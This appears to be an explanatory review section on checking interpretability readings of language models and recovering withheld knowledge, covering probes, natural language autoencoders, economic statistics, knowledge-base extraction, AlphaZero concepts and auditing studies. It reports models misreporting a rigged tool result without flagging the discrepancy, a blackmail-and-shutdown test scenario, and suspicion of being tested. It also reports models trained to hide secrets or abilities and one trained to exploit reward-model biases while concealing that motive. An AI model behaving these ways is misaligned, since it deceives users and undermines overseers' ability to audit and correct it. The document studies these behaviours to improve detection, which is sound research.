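Even a well-designed intervention can fail to remove the information it targets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). Deleting the first copy disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs *y*, because the second copy remains.

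Jiang found this in practice in models that track brackets or count ones in a string. After deleting a probe's direction, a newly trained probe matched the first probe's original accuracy. Deleting more directions until no linear probe beat chance reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. These tasks don't involve recalling facts, and the deletion targets only information that a linear probe can read.

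A feature's causal effect may also depend on how the sentence is worded. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that indicate which person in a sentence is about to receive something. Each feature identified its corresponding name perfectly, yet removing 15 of them left 98% of the answers correct. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features remained active, but removing one had less than half the effect it had with the original wording.

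### An answer that contradicts a tool

Researchers can also test a reading by checking whether an independent method supports it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own answer.

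The researchers compared this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was reading the problem contributed more to the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

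Because the graph does not depend on the verbalizer, this agreement makes it less likely that the verbalizer invented the early calculation. But both methods could still mislead in the same way, because people have to interpret the features and the descriptions, and someone who has just read about an early calculation may look for signs of it in the graph. Gradients can also poorly predict the effect of removing a feature. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers, compared with 12.1% for features that also ranked high in the probe. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and check whether the model then outputs 492.

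The graph also supports only part of the reading. At the token where the model misreported the result, the descriptions also referred to deception, but not at earlier tokens. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph provides no evidence for or against that conclusion.

### Tracing replies in Russian to the training data

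Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

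They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples.

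The discovery of the faulty examples is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because they led to a specific prediction that people could check outside the model. It does not prove that those examples caused the model to switch languages. To show that, the researchers would need to train a comparable model without the examples and see whether it still switched.

It also doesn't confirm that the model believed the user was Russian. The same faulty examples could have taught the model to represent only that a Russian answer was coming. The verbalizer may have added the user's supposed nationality itself, because it began as a copy of a Claude model and may have learned the same association from the same data.

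### Does suspicion of a test vary as predicted?

Some readings can't be checked against a document or arithmetic, such as those of evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

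The researchers could change how likely the model was to suspect a test, although they could not observe what it believed. To measure suspicion, they described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if a language model judged that any of the descriptions showed awareness of being tested. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's judgments on 97% of them.

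| What changed | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of ordinary use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% (2 of 50) on internal coding conversations |
| Steering towards or away from the idea of being tested | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

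In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never voiced suspicion. The descriptions can therefore contain information about testing that is missing from the model's answers.

These results may reflect the topic of testing more than a belief about being tested. The two coding conversations that the judge flagged were about designing evaluations. Steering adds a vector for testing to the activations, so a verbalizer that only reports this vector would pass the steering test. Realistic prompts contain fewer phrases typical of exams, so a verbalizer that mainly recovers the prompt's wording would pass the test that uses them. The three results together are stronger evidence of such a belief than any one alone, but a verbalizer that responded to anything associated with testing could produce all three.

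The blackmail test was an exception. It was the only evaluation in which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of responses, yet the NLA measured less awareness than the model expressed. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it, so the gap cannot be explained only by sampling fifty random tokens, which can easily miss a short passage in a response of several thousand. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a model suspects nothing just because the descriptions don't mention suspicion.

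### Why the percentage is not a degree of belief

The experiments test whether measured awareness rises and falls when the model's suspicion that it is being tested should. A measure can move in the right direction without matching the model's actual estimate of the chance of a test. If that estimate is 20% in one situation and 80% in another, a measure that rises from 1% to 3% would move correctly, and so would one that rises from 40% to 95%.

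The measured percentage also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description independently had a 0.5% chance of being judged to show awareness, reading 10 tokens per response would flag about 5% of responses, reading 50 would flag 22%, and reading 200 would flag 63%, even though the model's beliefs would be the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

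Small differences are unreliable even for such comparisons. With 2 of 50 coding conversations flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

Comparisons should also use the same version of an NLA. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks such as identifying whether a hint had misled a model. The NLAs improved on every task early in training, but longer training could make them worse on some tasks. A change in measured awareness could therefore come from switching NLA versions rather than from the model under study.

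## How can a reading be checked against the world?

A reading can describe a model's state accurately and still be false, because the model may be wrong. To check whether a claim is true, people have to compare it with something outside the model. Researchers have compared numerical estimates with official statistics and long lists of facts with web pages. In chess, they have tested whether grandmasters could learn ideas extracted from a program's internals.

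### Estimates compared with official statistics

In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested whether a model's activations give better economic estimates than its written answers. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the activation of the last token at layer 25. They then fitted a linear model to these activations, which works like a linear probe but outputs a number instead of a yes or no. The data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US listed companies, and regions of Germany, the UK and the EU.

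Counties in the same state tend to be similar, so the researchers always tested the linear model on states that were not in its training data. They scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in the right order, 0 if the order is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if it is reversed. The table shows some of the results.

| Statistic | Text answer | Linear model on activations |
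|---|---|---|
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| School leavers qualified for university, German districts | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Investment per employee, German districts | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, EU regions | 0.88 | 0.81 |
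| Life expectancy, EU regions | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The linear model did better than the text answers on most statistics, especially uncommon ones. On common statistics such as population and unemployment, the text answers were about as good or better. Neither method was much use for estimating investment per employee.

With only 50 labelled examples, the linear model beat the text answers on nearly every statistic. The comparison is uneven, as it was in the work of Gekhman and colleagues, because the linear model was trained on labelled examples and the text answers were not. But showing the model five worked examples in the prompt gave worse answers on average than the unfinished sentence. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, showed no consistent improvement over the model it was built from, although it did much better on the three county statistics where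 that model was weakest. A linear model on the original model's activations beat both models' text answers on most statistics.

### Estimating a statistic without labels

An auditor would like to estimate statistics that nobody has measured, and official figures let researchers test whether this is possible. Buckmann and colleagues withheld all the true values of one statistic and trained a small neural network to estimate the others from the model's activations. The network's estimates of the withheld statistic were usually worse than the answers the model gave when asked, so the activations do not seem to encode different statistics in one consistent way.

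A second version worked much better. The researchers added the model's own text answers for the withheld statistic to the training data, as if they were correct. The network then beat those answers almost every time, by an average of 7.2 percentage points of rank correlation. This is possible if many of the answers' errors are random, because the network can learn the pattern the answers share and ignore the noise. But if the model consistently underestimated incomes in rural counties, the network would probably learn to do the same.

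They also trained linear models on figures for US states and used them to estimate figures for counties. These estimates beat the text answers on most statistics, but for population they were worse than random. This failure occurred with Llama models but not with Microsoft's Phi models. They could identify it only by comparing the estimates with the actual county figures.

### Does the activation contain the figure?

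An accurate estimate doesn't show that the language model has stored the figure. Suppose an activation encodes that a county is rural, poor and in the South. If such counties tend to have more overdue mortgages, a linear model can learn this from 50 examples and estimate the county's figure well, even if the language model never encountered that county's mortgage data.

Several results suggest that much of the linear model's success comes from inference of this kind. The text answers gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, as we would expect if the language model had stored the figures. The linear model's estimates were close but not exact. For companies, Buckmann and colleagues also tried activations from a prompt that contained only the company's name. For most statistics, these worked as well as activations from prompts that also named the statistic, so the linear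 model was probably using general traits of the company. For regions, naming the statistic helped, which makes it more plausible that the language model retrieved or computed something specific.

The activations contain information that the other statistics in the dataset do not. When the researchers deleted some county figures and estimated them with standard methods, adding information from the activations reduced the average error by 14%. But the prompts that produced these activations again did not mention the missing statistic, so the gain came from general information about the county.

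Some of that general information may not require a language model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that nearby places tend to appear together in text, and that this is enough for simple word vectors to encode a map. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that word vectors contain much of the information about place and time that probes decode from language models. Buckmann and colleagues did not compare their activations with word vectors, so it is unclear how much of their result requires anything more complex.

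Looking at exceptions, such as a rich county with an unusually high share of overdue mortgages, could show whether the model stored a figure or inferred it. An estimate based on the county's general traits should be too low, while a stored figure would be right. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs a reasonable estimate, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model knows the figure.

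### Millions of facts from one model

Another approach is to have a model list what it has learned so that people can check the list. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) started from one subject, asked a model for facts about it, then asked about the people and things in those facts. Between 82% and 92% of the facts were correct.

The GPTKB project does this on a much larger scale. Each entry is a triple, such as (*Lolly Willowes*, author, Sylvia Townsend Warner). According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the first run produced 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours, for $3,500. It started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the researchers stopped it after ten rounds of expansion.

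That run identified things only by their names, so it could not distinguish the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, addressed this in GPTKB 2.0, which works as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 lists facts about a subject, using a short description to make clear which subject is meant.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, separates names from plain values such as dates.
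3. GPT-5-mini compares each name with similar entries and decides whether it refers to something already on the list.
4. GPT-5.1 writes a description of anything new, which then becomes a subject in its turn.

The run took 70 days, cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million people, places and things. Separating things that share a name removed some obvious errors. When the researchers identified things by name alone, the eurozone had 365 members. In GPTKB 2.0 it has 30, though the paper gives the true number as 21.

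### How accurate are the lists?

People checked a random sample of 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 against web pages and found that 94.5% were true and 2% were false. The evidence did not settle the rest, which were rated plausible or implausible. An automated judge with web search rated 92.8% of another 1,000 triples as true. If 2% of all triples in GPTKB 2.0 are false, it contains about 770,000 false triples that are not marked as false.

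The result also depends on how much context the judge has. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report that when the automated judge did not see the subject's description, the share rated true fell to 80% and the share rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. A statement about "Munich" can be true of the film but false of the city, so a claim has to identify its subject before anyone can check it.

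The model presumably learned many of these facts from web pages, so the pages are not fully independent evidence. A mistake that is common online could appear in both the list and the pages used to check it. The check is most informative for obscure subjects, where the model has had less text to learn from. About 37% of the entries in GPTKB 2.0 have no counterpart in Wikidata. The researchers could confirm that 90.5% of these refer to something real, compared with 96% of all entries.

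A website lets anyone trace how an entry was produced, including the alternatives the model considered when matching a name. This trace gives no reason to believe the entry, because the list has no references to outside sources. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a newer tool that lets users build such lists from other models and on topics of their choice.

### What prompting leaves out

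The accuracy figures cover only the facts a model lists, so a model can look more accurate by listing fewer. In a small test, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 facts per subject, and people judged 83.5% of them true without seeing a description of the subject. GPT-5-nano gave only 8 but scored 86.5%.

Prompting misses facts that a model has stored but fails to recall, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common for obscure subjects. It also misses the right answer when the activations rank it first but the model writes a wrong one, which then goes on the list. A true entry could also be a lucky guess, since the model normally has to write a fact only once for it to be listed.

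A list built from activations might fill some of these gaps, but none of these projects builds one. In the closest early attempt, *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Liu and Song (2020) ran text through models such as BERT and GPT-2 and extracted triples without asking the models any questions. According to *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), their method found triples contained in the text by using the models' attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. The facts therefore came from the text, and the model helped pick them out. To list facts that are in the model but not in the text, a tool would have to propose the entries itself, and a verbalizer doing this could add facts of its own.

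### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program has learned

Statistics and web pages can only confirm what somebody has already recorded. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for knowledge that people lacked. AlphaZero is a game-playing system, not a language model, and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person.

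For a given position, the researchers took the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred and a worse sequence it had considered. They looked for a direction in its activations, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that scored the preferred sequence higher at each step. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and collected other positions where it favoured AlphaZero's plan.

The researchers wanted concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn. They removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts because the earlier version already knew them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because their directions could be described at least as well using activations from human games as using those from AlphaZero's own games.

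Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They were not told which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
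| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because whole-number changes with that average, eight rises and two falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, the gain is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

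In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

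The study had a control group for the weaker versions of AlphaZero it taught, but not for its human students. The weaker versions learned a concept faster from positions chosen for that concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Those trained on the chosen positions also improved more when tested on random positions, so the chosen positions may have been better teaching material in general.

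No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero solutions for comparison, so the participants may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it. The activations were used to choose the examples, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. Puzzles chosen without the activations might have taught them just as much.

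The test also counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. It therefore measured whether players learned what the program taught, and a player who learned a bad habit from it would have been scored as a success. This is a minor problem in chess, because AlphaZero's results give good reason to trust its moves. But if a language model successfully taught people its views on medicine or economics, that alone would not show that the views were true.

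Teaching the grandmasters by example avoided the need for a shared vocabulary, but it also gave them a skill instead of a statement they could check. The researchers could describe individual plans, but they found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. This may be a general problem with very capable systems. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%.

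### What a correct prediction supports

When there is no record of a fact, people can sometimes check it by waiting for an event or taking a measurement. Suppose a model processes a bridge's maintenance logs, and a verbalizer outputs "The model expects a crack in the north pier." If engineers inspect the pier and find a crack, the claim about the bridge is practically certain.

The claim about the model is not. Perhaps the model worked out from the logs where the crack would be. Or perhaps the verbalizer recognised only that the text was about an old bridge, and knew that such bridges often crack there. Suppose that the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, and that a reading would be right 90% of the time under the first and 60% under the second. After one correct prediction, the probability of the first explanation is

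0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

The probability of the first explanation has risen only from 50% to 60%, because the second explanation also predicted success fairly well. If the crack were somewhere so unexpected that a guess would be right only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 95%. A surprising prediction that proves correct is therefore much better evidence about the model than an ordinary one. Finding out whether the model used the information would still require the causal tests described in the previous section.

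A model's training cutoff can also rule out some explanations for a correct reading. In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff of September 2021 when comparing its answers with British survey data and official statistics. The model can't have stored anything that happened after the cutoff, so a correct estimate for a later date must come from inference or luck. Such an estimate doesn't show whether the target model or the reading method made the inference.

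### When nobody can check the answer

People can check a claim's consequences even when there is no record of it, no feasible experiment to test it and no competent judge to assess it. For example, a reading might indicate that two companies secretly agreed on prices ten years ago, though nobody kept a record. If they did agree, their prices should at least have moved together. But prices would also move together if both companies faced the same costs, so the strength of this evidence depends on how poorly other explanations account for it.

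Beyond that, people have to rely on how well the method has done on similar claims they could check. This can mislead them, as the county population estimates show, because the method failed there despite working on most other statistics. An auditor also has to decide which checkable claims are similar enough, and ARC's diamond example illustrates this problem of generalisation.

Tests on a model cannot replace evidence about the world. Kazei points out that a model's decision to refuse a question must be encoded somewhere in its activations, because the model's own computation produces it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent its correctness at all. Researchers could therefore prove that a model holds a belief without knowing whether the belief is true.

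## Can these methods recover facts a model has been trained to withhold?

These methods can often recover withheld facts, but unusual prompts have so far worked about as well as reading the model's activations, and sometimes much better. In the experiments below, somebody trained or instructed the model to withhold information, whereas the gaps between knowledge and answers in earlier sections were accidental.

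Many researchers plant the secret themselves, because they then know what the model has learned and can score every reading as right or wrong.

### Three planted secrets

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced a model that gives hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the party game Taboo. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended the idea to three kinds of secret:

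- **A secret word.** Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about one word, such as "gold". The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
- **The user's gender.** Another copy of Gemma learned from 500 answers that all suited a woman, or all suited a man, on subjects such as how much iron to eat.
- **An encoded instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits. One such instruction asks for as few words as possible.

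The researchers also trained each model to refuse when asked for the secret. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. The table shows the auditor's results after someone had asked for the secret directly. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the instruction, GPT-4 scored the guesses for similarity from 0 to 100.

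| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens tokens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Labels of sparse-autoencoder features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| The model's completion of a reply begun for it | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| A message the model wrote in the user's role | 7 | 97 | 98 |

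The last two methods need no access to activations, yet they did best on all three secrets. The gender result can't come from a fixed guess. It averages over models trained on a female user and models trained on a male one, so a method that always answered "female" would score 50%.

Cywiński and colleagues tested ten ways of beginning the reply about gender on a separate set of questions, and success ranged from 45% to 88%. They could pick the best opening because they already knew the secret. An auditor who has no model with a known secret to practice on might pick an opening that does no better than guessing. The choice mattered much less for the encoded instruction, where all ten openings scored at least 98%.

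None of the methods worked well on the secret word. The model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the word, and its activations then contain little about the word for any method to read. If a method finds nothing after a refusal, that is therefore weak evidence that the model does not know the fact.

When the auditor instead worked from requests for hints, the hints alone let it guess the word 42% of the time. Adding tokens from any of three internal methods doubled this to about 85%. As a control, the researchers took the same kinds of readings from the original Gemma, which had never learned the secret word. With those readings, the auditor's success fell to between 9% and 30%, below its rate with hints alone. The useful information must therefore have come from what the fine-tuned model had learned rather than from the text of the conversation.

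Cywiński and colleagues conclude that internal methods are the most effective at recovering the secret word. They base this conclusion on the requests for hints, where they did not test the two prompting methods.

### Facts that developers have suppressed

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models that already withheld facts. Open models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have stored the facts.

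The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To find out what a good answer should contain, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, kept the claims that appeared at least three times, and had Gemini 3 Flash verify them. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts. The facts come from other language models instead of documents, so an error that both models share would count as true.

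Three methods most reliably increased truthful answers from Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat, showing it truthful answers to unrelated questions first, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. Ten ordinary answers per question from the smaller model together contained 26% of the reference facts, compared with 73% for ten answers after fine-tuning.

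None of the fine-tuning examples were about the censored topics, so the model could not have learned the facts from them. A few of the additional facts may still be good guesses. For example, a model that has started to describe restrictions on a minority could add that the restrictions affect language and religion without having stored any particular report.

The methods may also work more by weakening the censorship than by making the model honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data helped too, though less, and so did filling the prompt with random conversations. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the facts, but it means that a more truthful answer on one topic does not guarantee honesty on another.

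The ranking of methods on planted secrets was a poor guide to their ranking on suppressed facts. Having the model write the user's message worked best for planted secrets, but it made answers from both Qwen models less honest. Sparse autoencoder labels had revealed the user's gender in most cases, but for the censored models most features merely reflected the words that activated them, and the researchers found no good evidence that the autoencoders helped.

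The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, where they greatly reduced refusals and false answers. No method eliminated false answers in any model.

### Can a censored model recognise its own falsehoods?

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether they could detect a false answer without extracting the true one. The simplest approach was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers treated as an upper bound. Like the P(True) score of Gekhman and colleagues, this approach doesn't require access to the model's activations.

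The framing of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead asked each model whether its last response had contained inaccuracies, Qwen3-32B still did well, but with more false alarms. The smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so an auditor who tried only this version would have concluded that it could not recognise its falsehoods.

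The researchers also trained linear probes on 306 pairs of identical statements. In each pair, one copy followed an instruction to be truthful and the other followed an instruction to give false information. The probes did nearly as well as self-classification on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. They take much less compute to run because the model doesn't have to write an assessment of every answer.

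The test left out answers on which the measures of truthfulness disagreed. Real audits would include such ambiguous answers, so accuracy would probably be lower.

### A recognition test

An auditor who has a list of possible answers can look for signs that the model recognises one of them. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect several possible details of a crime, only one of them real, and looks for a stronger reaction to the real one.

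The method presents a multiple-choice question to the model and records the activation at the last token of each option. It computes a direction the way Armstrong and colleagues did for correctness, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For a new question, it selects the option that scores highest along this direction, regardless of the model's answer. Ten questions were enough to estimate a useful direction for Gemma 2 9B.

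Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, a measure that does not reward a preference for one option. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25. On questions the models did not know, the test scored 0.28 to 0.40. It scored 0.85 on a model that Dingeto trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and 0.90 and 0.93 on two models that other researchers built to hide their abilities.

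To check whether the models use this direction, Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore has some influence on the answer, but adding it usually did not make the model choose that option.

The high accuracy applies only to concealed answers that the model gave correctly under honest conditions, so the right prompt would have revealed them anyway. The test is useful to an auditor who does not know the right prompt or trigger, but that auditor also has to distinguish a model that is hiding an answer from one that has none. The table shows the AUC for making this distinction from activations and from the model's visible behaviour.

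| Model | Activations | Behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Dingeto to answer wrongly | 0.72 | 0.65 | not listed |
| Unlocked by a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Blocked by a technique called circuit-breaking | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The two locked models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which made the concealment easier to detect from outside. Reading activations has a larger advantage when a model conceals an answer confidently. For this comparison, the method also needs the original, unmodified model, which outside auditors may not have.

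### What a low score means after unlearning

Developers sometimes use unlearning, a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. After Dingeto applied one unlearning method to Gemma 2 9B, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. Recognition also fell in two unlearned models from other researchers, from 0.85 to below 0.40 in one and from 0.91 to about 0.5 in the other.

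This is a clear difference from the models that merely hid their answers, but it does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. The unlearning method also works by distorting the model's activations on the forbidden subject, and the test reads those activations. A low score could therefore mean that the knowledge remains in a form the test cannot detect.

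When Dingeto removed only knowledge about cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Erased knowledge and knowledge the model never had produce the same low score, so an auditor needs to have tested the model before the unlearning to tell them apart.

The test also needs a list of candidate answers. For open questions, Dingeto built this list from the model's own answers, some of them sampled under conditions that made it cooperate. On a model trained to withhold trivia, the test picked the right answer 74% of the time, but a classifier given only the text of the candidates was right 68% of the time. An auditor who cannot make the model cooperate may not have the right answer on the list.

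### When to believe an activation oracle

An activation oracle needs no candidates because it writes its own answer, but it is hard to decide which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on 20 secret words and four oracles, with 6,000 trials for each combination of oracle and measure.

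Each oracle received activations from a model that had learned one of the words, but none of that model's text. Without the activations, its input would have been the same for every word, so it could have been right at most one time in 20. All four oracles did much better than that. This is stronger evidence that a verbalizer can obtain privileged information than the question-answering tests discussed earlier, which a model could pass by reading the text.

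The AUC in the table measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the ranges cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
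| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracles' written confidence scores were useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" practically every time, although only 22% of its answers were correct. In one example from another oracle, where the secret word was "blue", the written confidence was 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Confidence measured by agreement among samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

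Scoring a list of candidates more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles often wrote "secret" or "password", apparently taking these words from the question. When Torrielli and colleagues scored the candidates in those cases, the right word came first in a third to a half. An oracle's output probabilities can therefore contain information that its answer omits, much as Villuri and colleagues found for a model that always answered YES.

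Given a list of candidate answers, an auditor who kept only the more confident half of the oracle's answers would have been right at least nine times out of ten. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list. Agreement among samples and the probability of the written answer can still help the auditor decide which answers to investigate first, but neither can rule out a mistake that the oracle makes consistently.

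Even without a list of candidates, the experiment relied on known secrets, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on the task for three of the four oracles. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the model and 6% with activations from halfway, so an auditor who happened to choose the halfway layer would have learned almost nothing.

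### Looking for a hidden motive

A motive is harder to recover than a word, because it has no fixed wording and may explain dozens of behaviours. To test whether a motive could be recovered, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, and to conceal this. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of people. Four research teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three uncovered it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

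Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an automated auditor and a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The variant was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, rather than just list its odd habits.

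According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and in less than 3% when they could not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an NLA description of this as a known bias of reward models. However, NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

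When auditors could search training data, whether NLAs helped depended on how much of the data they could search. Auditors limited to the early training texts, which included the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no further benefit. Auditors with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the cause to be. NLAs improved these auditors' results.

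Sparse autoencoders had no feature for the motive and did not reliably help, whether or not training data was available. In earlier work, they could help when researchers trained them on the same data as the model under audit, including the invented documents. In this experiment, the researchers trained both the sparse autoencoder and the NLA on generic text that never mentioned the study.

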